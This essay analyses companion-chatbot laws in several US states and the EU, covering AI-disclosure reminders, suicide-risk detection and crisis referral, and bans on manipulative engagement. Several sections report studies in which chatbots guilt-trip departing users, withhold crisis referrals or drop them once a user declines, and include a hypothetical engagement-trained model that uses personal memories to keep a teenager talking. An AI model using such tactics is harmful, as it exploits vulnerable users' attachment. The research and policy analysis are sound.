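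Washington's drafting history complicates the count of forty notices. The bill as introduced required a notice at the start of the interaction and another whenever the user began a new session. The Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, a later version, kept the clause on new sessions, but the final text dropped it. An operator could therefore argue that the legislature no longer wanted a notice for every session. But that argument would make it harder for the operator to deny that the three-hour clock keeps running from one session to the next.

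Counting all use within a day would not close the gap here, because forty sessions a week come to only about 1 hour and 54 minutes a day. Someone who talks to the same companion only on Saturdays, for three and a half hours, gets a reminder despite about a quarter as much weekly use. Long sessions may well carry their own risks, such as lost sleep, but session length is a poor measure of dependence. The timer would be even less relevant for companions that exchange short messages with their users all day.

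The Commission's guidance also leaves open whether users must be notified once or in every session. It treats one notice before a person's first interaction as usually sufficient, but elsewhere calls for notice at least once at the start of an interactive session. The user with forty sessions might get one notice or forty, plus any periodic reminders the provider thinks necessary for an AI companion.

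### Users who already know

The main objection to repeated reminders is that users of companion chatbots don't need the information. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, made this argument in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. The paper reports no new experiment. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know that their companions aren't human and become strongly attached anyway.

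They also think reminders could do harm. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip about them. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder might strengthen the attachment it was meant to weaken. A lonely user may also find it painful to be reminded that the one companion who seems supportive isn't a person. In the most extreme case, they warn, a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot, a wish that appeared in the final message of a young person who died by suicide.

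The first half of this argument, that knowing they are talking to an AI doesn't prevent users from becoming attached, is fairly convincing, but the claims of harm are more speculative. One message can't show that a reminder caused or worsened anything, and users who already knew may ignore the notice. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts, and they ask for research on when to send them and when to pause them. State law sets maximum intervals, so an operator that sees an emotional conversation developing can give the reminder early, at a calmer moment, but can't postpone one that is due.

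The wording could matter as much as the timing. Campos-Castillo, interviewed in Higley's *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (2026), described New York's law as requiring a statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". The enacted text, *Section 1702* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. The sentence about emotion comes from a separate New York State Senate bill. That sentence addresses a different belief, because someone who knows that a companion is a program may still think that it cares. It might therefore weaken a user's attachment more than the enacted wording would, and it might also hurt more.

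Teenagers can know that an AI companion is artificial and still feel guilt, a sense of obligation, grief or distress. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) found this in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, which analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions. The teenagers also described comfort and a chance to rehearse relationships, as well as dependence and trouble at school.

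Nobody verified these writers' ages. The researchers used a language model to estimate from each post whether its author was probably between 13 and 17, and it was right about 91% of the time in a check of 1,000 posts. They selected posts with search terms for things like attachment and distress, so the sample can't show how common such feelings are among teenagers. It does show that people can have these feelings while fully aware that the companion is an AI. A reminder might still make the feelings milder, but Reddit posts can't show whether it would.

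### Experiments on labels and reminders

No published experiment appears to have tested the statutory AI reminder, given every hour or every three hours, or the break reminder on people who use a companion regularly. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) said it was unclear how effective California's safeguards would be, or how effective they would have to be to comply with the law, and both questions remain open. The closest evidence comes from experiments that showed people a label once and then measured what they thought.

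*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants talked with a chatbot that tried to change their minds about a policy. Some of them saw a notice that it was an AI, together with the EU's label for AI-generated content. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the notice and by 13.1 points with it. The experiment was precise enough to rule out an effect of the notice larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants hadn't overlooked the notice, since 97.8% of those who saw it recalled it correctly. It also made no meaningful difference to how warmly they felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. Telling participants that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce persuasion.

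An earlier experiment on written messages, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), had a similar result. Policy messages were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an expert AI model, labeled as written by a human policy expert, or not labeled.

The most relevant label experiment dealt with sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three labels with no label among 2,610 people. A basic notice that the system was an AI had no detectable effect. A label warning of sycophancy lowered people's moral trust in the system by 0.18 standard deviations and their likelihood of returning to it by 0.15, both small effects. But it had little influence on whether people accepted the system's advice, and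 neither it nor a stronger version changed how much they felt understood, validated and cared for. That feeling probably has more to do with people's attachment to a companion chatbot than trust does.

These results are discouraging for the plain notice as a remedy for dependence, but they are indirect. The participants were in a study and hadn't spent months talking to the same character every night. A reminder that interrupts such a conversation may work better or worse than a label at its start.

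Repeating a notice might also make it less effective. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), participants used chatbots without warnings, then with short in-chat warnings about possible risks. Based on their experiences, the study recommends limiting redundant warnings, managing repetition and letting users control how often warnings appear. Because all participants had the warnings second, the study can't separate the warnings' effect on behaviour from other changes over time. Its advice is still hard to reconcile with a fixed hourly notice. The Commission also asks providers to avoid "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message because it is always there.

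Two longer trials show how researchers could test the reminder properly. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with the companion app Replika or to a control group for 21 days. It hypothesized that people who long for connection see the chatbot as more human-like, and that this increases its effect on their relationships with other people. If so, a reminder would have to make the companion seem less human-like, which is harder than telling users what it is. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and measured loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence. It varied the chatbot's voice and the topics of conversation. A similar trial could instead vary the reminder, with one group seeing none and the others seeing it hourly or every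 three hours. Given the warnings about isolated users, it would need a plan for participants who became distressed.

### Where people are deceived

The case for notices is much stronger when people don't know they are talking to an AI. In a sales experiment by Luo and colleagues, telling customers that they were dealing with an AI cut purchases by over 79%, according to *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026). This shows that the fact mattered to customers and that a seller may have a strong reason to hide it. It doesn't prove that the customers were better off for being told, since some may have turned down an offer that suited them.

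People may also reveal more to a chatbot they mistake for a human. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two chatbots that differed in little except that one was introduced as a human and the other as an AI. They disclosed more to the supposed human. This seems to contradict Campos-Castillo's view that people confide in chatbots because they aren't human. Both could be right about different people, since someone who has chosen an AI companion may like that it is artificial, while someone new to chatbots may open up more readily to a person. The experiment is also too small to support a firm conclusion.

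The state companion laws are a poor fit if deception is the main concern. California, Oregon and Washington cover companion apps, whose users mostly know they are talking to an AI, but all three exempt at least some customer service bots, whose users may wonder whether a person is typing. Article 50(1) fits better because it covers helpdesk chatbots as well as companions. The Commission also applies it to AI agents that make bookings, negotiate or send messages for someone. These agents should disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for wherever they are reasonably likely to interact with a human. The people they contact haven't chosen to talk to an AI and may have no other way of finding out that they are.

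An opening notice should become more useful as models improve, because more users who don't already know they are talking to an AI would otherwise mistake it for a human. A more human-like model also makes a companion more attractive to users who already know it is an AI, but the three-hour reminder becomes no more informative for them.

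## Detecting suicidal users and referring them to crisis services

An operator can show every user the same AI notice without knowing anything about them. But a crisis referral has to reach a user when they are in danger, so the operator needs a way to recognise that danger. The companion chatbot laws therefore require a crisis protocol rather than just a message.

### The steps of a protocol

A full protocol has four steps. The system detects that a user may be suicidal, refers them to a crisis service, withholds content that could make things worse, and follows up if the danger continues. Oregon addresses all four steps, while California and Washington address only the first three.

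| Step | California | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | "Evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" | "Reasonable methods", which must also pick up eating disorders | "Evidence-based methods" for detecting thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or intent |
| Refer | A crisis service, such as a hotline or text line | "Appropriate crisis resources", including a hotline or text line | The 988 lifeline, with contact information and a hyperlink |
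| Withhold | Prevent suicide and self-harm content | Reasonable measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it | Prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm |
| Follow up | No requirement | No requirement | Further intervention, designed with clinical best practices, for users who go on expressing suicidal thoughts |

Only the referral requirement is specific enough for a programmer to implement directly from the statute. The detection requirement depends on words like "reasonable" and "evidence-based", which make it a standard in Kaplow's sense.

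California's detection clause is also oddly placed in the section on annual reports, separate from the referral duty. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. An operator could argue that the clause's sentence about evidence-based methods applies only to the figures it sends to the state. That reading seems strained, since an operator can't refer suicidal users without detecting them. The Oregon Legislative Assembly avoided the problem by writing detection into the protocol.

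The Washington State Legislature defines self-harm as intentional self-injury but tells operators to look for self-harm "including eating disorders". Gluck asks how an operator would distinguish harmful talk about food from ordinary health questions. The referral may also be unsuitable, because a suicide hotline isn't the obvious place to send someone with an eating disorder. However, the word "appropriate" lets an operator add a specialist service.

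### Recognising who is in danger

Clinicians grade suicide risk, because someone who sometimes wishes not to wake up needs a different response from someone with a plan for tonight. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) tested whether automated tools can do the same. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels: no sign of personal risk, passive thoughts of death, active thoughts with signs of planning, and a recent or imminent attempt. The researchers then ran the posts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for self-harm content. Chatbot developers commonly use tools of this kind.

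The tool scored 0.860 at separating the two lower levels from the two higher ones. This is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of posts labelled high-risk that really were) with recall (the share of high-risk posts that the tool caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. But 335 of the 516 posts were high-risk, so a tool that labelled every post high-risk would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.79. The moderation tool did better, though not by much.

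The tool graded severity poorly. Its average F1 across the four levels was 0.395, against 0.238 for random guessing. It tended to overstate severity, putting 69 of the 123 posts with signs of planning into the top category. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model, reached an average F1 of 0.562 when Krishnan and colleagues gave it the psychiatrist's definitions of the levels.

The comparison favours the language models somewhat, because the same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, the prompt and the labels. Since every post came from a forum about suicide, the 0.860 doesn't measure how often the tool would detect a suicidal remark in an ordinary conversation. On a second set of 405 short statements, some unrelated to self-harm, the tool's high-risk score fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, because it treated too many milder statements as severe.

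California's statute calls for the same referral at every level of severity, although Krishnan and colleagues think that laws like it are turning the distinction between passive distress and active planning into a compliance requirement. A crude detector may be good enough for a duty to show a phone number, since a false alarm does the user little harm. Grading severity matters more for Oregon's follow-up duty, because a clinician would presumably want a different intervention for a passing thought than for a plan. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review of eleven studies, found a similar weakness in chatbots. Their answers matched expert judgment reasonably well at the extremes of risk but consistently failed to distinguish the levels in between.

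Evidence that the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale works for a clinician interviewing a patient doesn't show that a chatbot can apply it to what users type. An operator might still try to meet the "evidence-based" requirement by citing this established clinical scale, on which Krishnan and colleagues based their four levels.

Some users only hint at suicidal thoughts. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that Mpathic, a Seattle company, tested six major models with benchmarks that clinicians helped build. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had found the same pattern with teenagers' conversations, where chatbots on every platform it tested missed "breadcrumbs" of a crisis.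 For instance, they focused on a medical explanation when they should have urgently directed the teenager to professional help.

The statutes require a referral when a user "expresses" suicidal thoughts, but none specifies whether a hint counts. If it doesn't, an operator can satisfy the referral clause while missing many users a trained listener would worry about.

### The first reply

When users explicitly express suicidal thoughts, general-purpose chatbots now almost always refer them to crisis services. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Each conversation opened with one of 15 statements that clinicians had adapted from the Columbia scale. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five active suicidal thoughts, and five an intention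 to act.

Every conversation included a referral, and in 2,542 of them (99.7%) it came in the first reply. Nepal and colleagues counted any suggestion to contact a person or service outside the conversation, but nearly all the first referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. In 73% of the conversations, the chatbot also asked about the user's safety. The audit didn't record whether replies contained a working link to 988, so it can't show how many replies would satisfy Oregon's version of the rule.

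This supports part of the prediction that a prescriptive rule stops separating safe products from unsafe ones once every model does what it requires. Among these 17 chatbots, an enforcer who tested only the first reply to an explicit statement would learn almost nothing about which company had the better protocol.

### Companion apps in the Singapore evaluation

The situation is very different for the products that the state laws are mainly about. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight deployed configurations through their public interfaces. Most of the research team works at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body, and one member is at the safety research organisation FAR.AI. Four configurations were companion apps: Replika and three characters on Character.AI (a best friend, a therapist and a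 bullying cheerleader). The other four were the general-purpose models Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

A language model played six people, ranging from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. In half of the 960 conversations, each 20 turns long, the person had passive suicidal thoughts, and in the other half an explicit plan. A second language model, GPT-5.4, checked every chatbot reply for seven kinds of protective behaviour and nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as shaming the user, glorifying suicide or taking the place of professional care.

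| | Companion apps | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviours per conversation | 15.1 | 5.0 |
| Conversations with a crisis referral, passive thoughts | 5.4% | 82.9% |
| Conversations with a crisis referral, explicit plan | 17.9% | 96.7% |

A simulated user told a companion app about a suicide plan in 240 conversations, and the app never made a crisis referral in 197 of them. The Character.AI characters fully recognised the danger less often when the user had a plan (17% to 28% of conversations, depending on the character) than when the user had only passive suicidal thoughts (62% to 88%).

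Among the general-purpose models, Grok averaged 12.0 harmful behaviours per conversation, about as many as Replika, while the other three averaged about 2.7. All 60 of Grok's planning conversations contained at least five harmful behaviours, yet at least 52 of them must also have included a referral, because only 8 of the 240 planning conversations with general-purpose models lacked one. Most of Grok's planning conversations would therefore have complied with a law that required only a referral, which is a good reason for the separate clauses on withholding harmful content.

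The counts are less exact than they look because one reply can contain several harmful behaviours and GPT-5.4 was the only judge. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but this didn't test whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. Still, judging errors can't easily explain referral rates that range from 5.4% to 82.9%.

The evaluation shows that an app can hold long conversations about suicide without doing what general-purpose models do by default. It didn't test compliance with American law. Liao and colleagues wrote the personas for Singapore, with local languages and Singlish, and a company can switch on extra safeguards for users in California.

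### Whether the law produced the referral

California's referral duty took effect in January 2026, and nine months later every chatbot in the audit by Nepal and colleagues made referrals. There are several reasons to doubt that the statute caused this.

The practice had spread before the duty applied. *Evaluation of the Current State of Chatbots for Digital Health*, a 2023 review, found that only 16 of 36 health chatbots gave a coherent and appropriate response to messages about suicide, and that 14 of those 16 pointed users to a crisis helpline or emergency service. By early 2026 the position had changed. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) describes a test by Slingshot, the maker of a rival mental health chatbot called Ash, in which ChatGPT 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all sent users to crisis resources when asked directly about suicide. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025, two months before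 California enacted its law. (On subtler prompts, ChatGPT 5.2 gave harmful responses 42% of the time and Ash 6%, a comparison that Slingshot had an obvious interest in.)

The audit also queried the models directly, not through a companion platform. The statutory duty falls on operators, who could add a referral with a separate filter, but these models gave referrals without any operator's safeguards or hidden instructions. They included models from four Chinese developers, and the queries came from Virginia, which has no companion chatbot law of the kind that Tobey and colleagues counted. This suggests that the referrals result from how developers train their models.

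Developers had other reasons to train them this way. Axios points to growing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* describes companies making these decisions while policymakers and the public are still debating the issue. California's bill dates from January 2025, so some companies may have acted in anticipation of it. Separating these causes would require comparing similar products that are and aren't covered by a law, and none of these studies does that.

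The referral duty was probably not the main cause of the uniform first reply. But it may prevent a developer from dropping the referral in a later model trained to be less cautious, and it gives a state a specific requirement to enforce against companion apps like those in the Singapore evaluation. The duty could make a large difference for those apps, even though it looks redundant for ChatGPT.

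### After the user says no

Most of the audit by Nepal and colleagues tested what chatbots did after a user declined a referral. The simulated user declined with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." If the next reply still recommended outside help, the user declined again, up to ten times. Nepal and colleagues defined a chatbot's *persistence* as the number of refusals after which it still recommended help, from 0 to 10. The user then asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history, which tested whether the chatbot would bring up help again unprompted.

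Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest mean persistence (0.01) and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest (9.94). Eight chatbots dropped the referral after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, while 27% of all conversations still contained one after the tenth. A company's most capable models weren't consistently more persistent than its cheaper ones. In one exchange, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers for two countries. After a single refusal, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The reply included a question about safety but no mention of outside help.

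However, how often a model repeats a referral is a poor measure of care. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referral almost every time but asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies to refusals, while the four Claude models asked in more than 90% of theirs. The two larger GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models and their cheaper counterparts repeated the referral and asked about safety more often, and usually also advised users to put anything dangerous out of reach.

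The chatbots rarely tried to find out why a user was refusing help. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 173 (2.0%) asked what was getting in the way. A user might be afraid that the police will come, or have had a bad experience with a hotline, and repeating the hotline number doesn't address either concern.

Chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (rank correlation -0.80). The measure of self-presentation was one of the less certain ones. Four language models coded the same sample of replies, and their estimates of how many contained it ranged from 14.5% to 35%.

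The chatbots did respond to severity, but unevenly. They sustained an average of 4.3 refusals after a statement of intent and 3.0 after a passive wish to be dead. The difference was larger after a change of subject, when chatbots returned to the referral in 68% of conversations that had begun with intent and 40% of those that had begun with passive thoughts.

### Old and new versions

The audit tested two consecutive versions of five of the chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in all five pairs. The largest declines were in the two OpenAI pairs, where mean persistence fell by about half. Other measures in the audit did not follow this pattern.

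| Older and newer version | Still referring after ten refusals | Referred again after the change of subject | Replies to refusals that asked about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | 54.7%, 26.0% | 78.7%, 82.7% | 97.4%, 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna | 66.0%, 20.7% | 89.3%, 54.7% | 97.0%, 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash | 99.3%, 89.3% | 99.3%, 96.7% | 2.0%, 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, 5.5 | 0%, 0% | 58.7%, 76.0% | 90.7%, 100% |
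| Claude Sonnet 5, 5.5 | 0%, 0% | 36.7%, 35.3% | 97.2%, 99.4% |

The finding that newer versions persist less is solid, but it doesn't mean they handle these conversations worse overall. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 returned to the referral more often than their predecessors, and four of the five newer versions asked about safety slightly more often.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, found improvement on a broader measure. They simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and mania, and scored how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was. Newer versions generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. The study also used older models than the audit by Nepal and colleagues did. Scores worsened as conversations went on, which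 again suggests that testing only the first reply misses much of the danger.

Behaviour after a refusal changed substantially between releases a few months apart, while the first reply, which the statutes prescribe, stayed the same. This difference is important for judging how durable the statutory rules are.

### How far to trust the audit

Nepal and colleagues accessed the models through a programming interface. The consumer apps may add their own instructions and safety layers, so a user of the ChatGPT app could get a different response to a refusal. The simulated user had no age or history and declined in the same words every time, whereas real people explain themselves, waver or change their minds. All the conversations were in English.

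The main difficulty is that nobody knows how many times a chatbot should repeat its advice to seek help. Giving up at the first "no" is hard to defend when someone has said they intend to die. But a person who hears the same advice ten times may close the app, and then the chatbot can't help. Nepal and colleagues treat the right response as an open question that needs experiments on whether people go on to seek help. Their ranking therefore describes how persistent chatbots are and shouldn't be used to rank their safety.

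### Whether referrals lead to help

A referral helps only if the user acts on it or at least remembers it later. Earlier research summarised by Nepal and colleagues suggests that many users may not act on it. When people search online about suicide and see crisis line details, only a minority call. Many patients who leave emergency care after a suicidal crisis don't attend their follow-up appointments. Programmes to encourage help-seeking have improved attitudes towards it but, on average, not behaviour. People with the worst symptoms are often the most reluctant to seek help.

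None of that evidence comes from people whom a chatbot referred. Chatbot users might respond better because the referral comes during a conversation they chose to have, or worse because many of them use a chatbot to avoid talking to a person. Even a small effect could justify the rule, since the message costs almost nothing to send and a few extra calls could save lives. Dwight Holton, head of the crisis-line operator Lines for Life, supported Oregon's bill because it tries to turn a crisis into "a moment of intervention, of hope" (Willamette Week, *New Guardrails for AI Companions Could Be Coming to Oregon*, 2026).

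The evidence counts against treating the referral as the end of an operator's responsibility. Programmes that train ordinary people in suicide prevention, such as Question, Persuade, Refer, teach them to ask someone directly about suicide, persuade that person to accept help, and connect them to it. The referral clauses require only the last of these steps, and only in a limited form.

### Oregon's open clause

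The case for a fixed rule is strongest when users state suicidal thoughts explicitly. In those cases, even Coglianese and Crum accept a hotline message as a suitable response. Reason Foundation's testimony on Washington's bill, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended*, went further and called for "clear, objective requirements on concrete product features". It also proposed a narrow legal defence for companies that adopt a set of protocols in good faith, including one for crisis referrals. This would help small operators. But a chatbot would meet the referral part of such a defence whether it gave a number once and dropped the subject or handled the rest of the conversation skilfully.

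Of the three laws, only Oregon's has a clause about how the chatbot should handle the conversation after a referral. The protocol must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to establish how the chatbot provides "additional intervention" for a user who continues to express suicidal thoughts or intent. This is mostly a process duty, because the operator has to bring clinical expertise into the design but the clause doesn't require any particular response or result. It can therefore stay in force as models and clinical knowledge change.

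This Oregon duty applies only when the user *continues to express* suicidal thoughts, and someone who refuses a referral may not do that. The simulated user in the audit by Nepal and colleagues expressed suicidal thoughts at the start and afterwards said only things like "I don't want to talk to anyone else." One line, about nobody ever understanding, sounded hopeless but didn't mention suicide. The law's text leaves unclear whether such replies count as continued expression. An operator could argue that Oregon required nothing more in those conversations, even if the chatbot went straight on to medieval history. An enforcer could reply that a refusal seconds after a statement of intent is part of the same expression.

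The clause also relies on best practices that hardly exist yet for chatbots. Gluck notes that Oregon leaves "additional intervention" undefined, so operators can't tell whether they should take a more active role or only offer more resources. They could bring in a clinician. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) set out to implement such a procedure in a mental health chatbot, and describe research on human oversight and crisis response in these products as limited. The procedure would be much harder to implement in a companion app with millions of users and no clinical staff.

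California's wording may even discourage helpful conversations about suicide. Operators must report their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Read literally, this could cover asking whether the user is safe. The legislature presumably meant to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, but a cautious company might show the hotline number and refuse to discuss the subject further. Oregon's narrower ban covers content that encourages suicide or self-harm, so it allows chatbots to ask the questions that suicide prevention training recommends.

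With a small amendment, Oregon's clause would better address the problem the audit found. The follow-up duty could apply when a user declines a referral as well as when the user repeats a suicidal thought. The law could then require operators to test each new release in conversations that continue after the user declines, testing that Nepal and colleagues recommend, without prescribing how many times a chatbot should repeat itself.

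## Bans on manipulation and on fostering emotional dependence

A crisis protocol responds to danger that shows up in what the user writes. Laws in Washington, Colorado, Connecticut and the European Union also restrict what a chatbot may do to keep a user attached, such as pleading with a teenager who wants to log off. Their wording differs enough to affect which cases a regulator can win.

Section 4 of Washington's HB 2225, *An Act Relating to regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), lists eight tactics that operators must guard against when the user is a minor. They include excessive praise, mimicking a romance, encouraging the user to keep secrets from parents, and simulating guilt or loneliness when the user wants to end a conversation. Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) repeats the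 eight tactics almost word for word. Colorado's clause, which the Colorado Attorney General's *ADMT Chatbot Act Rulemaking* (2026) quotes, has no such list.

Lawyers have described Connecticut's law differently. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) quoted a ban on offering minors any companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, and Tobey and colleagues, who work at the same firm, repeated the description in September. The enacted text contains no such capability test. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), records that a Senate amendment changed the provisions on AI companions, though its summary still uses the words "capable of". The test is still worth examining because other legislatures may try it.

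| Text | Operative words | What a regulator must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | "reasonable measures to prohibit the use of manipulative engagement techniques" | The operator knew the user was a minor, or aimed the chatbot at minors, and lacked reasonable measures |
| Colorado | "reasonable measures" against a response that "simulates emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports" | The operator knew the user was a minor and lacked reasonable measures |
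| Connecticut, as enacted | Measures "that meet or exceed industry standards" against techniques "intended to extend interaction" | The operator knew or had reason to believe the user was a minor, and its measures fell below industry standards |
| Connecticut, earlier wording | "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" listed behaviour | The operator offered the companion to a minor and could have foreseen the capability |
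| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | The technique materially distorted people's behaviour, or aimed to, by impairing their ability to decide, and caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm |

### Problems of proof

The three enacted state clauses concern the measures an operator takes. Sound precautions can therefore excuse a bad output, but a regulator could also win a case against an operator with no safeguards even without evidence of a manipulative message. An earlier version of Washington's bill told operators to "prohibit" the techniques, and the legislature then added the words "reasonable measures to".

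None of the three clauses requires proof that a minor was harmed. But a private claimant in Washington has to sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which requires an injury to "business or property". A teenager's distress wouldn't be enough, although money spent to please an AI companion might be. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) thinks plaintiffs can prove a violation more easily under Washington's detailed list than under the more general clauses in California and Oregon. That is probably right, but they still have to prove the injury. In Connecticut, only the attorney general can enforce these provisions.

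Connecticut's reference to industry standards could weaken its clause. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios to warn them of a storm, a US appeals court held that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. A court applying "reasonable measures" can reach the same conclusion about chatbots. That would be harder in Connecticut, where an operator can answer that its safeguards match everyone else's. The standard will rise if good operators improve, but there may be no standard for a new tactic.

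Colorado's word "simulates" is awkward because, read literally, it describes a chatbot that pretends to depend emotionally on the user ("I can't cope without you"). Legislators were presumably at least as worried about users coming to depend on the chatbot, and the attorney general's proposed rules treat the clause as covering both. The bill as introduced covered only "a statement" that simulates dependence (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The enacted clause extends to "formulating, structuring, or optimizing" a response, which can plausibly include choices a developer makes in training.

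The Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* (2026), which the House rejected in April, would have addressed dependence directly by banning "grooming behavior", defined as a pattern of interaction that builds trust with a minor "for the purpose of increasing dependence". A regulator could have considered months of conversation together, but would also have had to prove that purpose.

Article 5 protects adults as well as minors, and its list of techniques is open-ended, but the other elements are hard for a regulator to prove, including distorted behaviour and significant harm. An AI companion may flatter a user into staying up late every night without causing harm that a court would call significant. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, help the regulator because they allow for harm that accumulates over time and don't require the company to have intended it. Article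 5(1)(b) is often a better basis for a case about a child. It prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, so the regulator needn't show that the technique was manipulative or deceptive, but must still prove distorted behaviour and significant harm.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides the best evidence that companion apps use such tactics. It first measures how often people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. Farewells appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two datasets from newer companions. Users who talked the most were the most likely to say goodbye, doing so in more than half of the longest conversations.

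They then tested six of the most-downloaded companion apps. In each of 1,200 conversations, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and said goodbye. The apps answered 37% of the goodbyes with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies made the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"). Others offered something the user would miss by going, such as a selfie the companion had taken that day, or had the character metaphorically hold the user back. The goodbyes were simulated, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". Someone who has talked to the same character for a year might get different replies.

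To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,300 US adults chatted with a simulated companion that used the same tactics. After people said goodbye, manipulative replies increased their time in the chat, messages sent and words written by up to 14 times. Even small increases can produce large multiples here, because people normally do very little after saying goodbye. The experiments are still good evidence that the tactics cause people to stay, which the test of the apps couldn't show.

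Anger or curiosity, not enjoyment, made people stay. In the last experiment, the tactics also made participants more inclined to quit the app and criticize it, especially when the companion's language was coercive or needy. So operators already have some commercial reason to avoid the crudest tactics and to look for ones that users don't resent.

Washington's clause on simulated guilt and abandonment would cover many of these replies if the user were a minor. It doesn't obviously cover the offer of a selfie, which works through curiosity. A regulator would have to argue that the offer was designed to discourage "taking breaks", another item on the list, or that the list isn't exhaustive. The researchers measured the effect in adults, whom none of the three state clauses would protect.

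### A tactic on no list

Suppose an operator trains a new companion model to keep conversations going, and the model learns, without anyone at the company planning it, to recall something personal just as a user is about to leave. A 15-year-old says she should go to bed, and the companion asks whether her grandfather liked the song she had been practising for him. The memory is accurate and the question is kind. She answers, and they talk for another forty minutes. This happens most nights, with a different memory each time.

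Washington's clause is the most likely of the enacted state clauses to cover this. It introduces the eight tactics with "including", which suggests that they are examples, and its general words cover techniques that cause the chatbot to "prolong an emotional relationship". The parties would probably dispute whether the question was "manipulative", which the statute doesn't define. Courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the examples listed with it, and Washington's examples mostly involve pressure, flattery or secrecy. An operator can be fairly sure that the clause covers simulated guilt, but would have to guess whether it covers the memories.

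Read literally, Colorado's clause favours the operator, because the companion asked about the user's grandfather but didn't claim to need her or turn her against her family. The attorney general could reply that training a model to prolong conversations amounts to "optimizing" responses for dependence, but a violation still requires each response to simulate dependence or isolation. The clause is flexible, but that leaves operators unsure what it allows, and it may not cover this case anyway. Another provision in the proposed rules might do more. It would switch off memory between sessions by default for minors, which would prevent the tactic without anyone having to decide whether it was manipulative.

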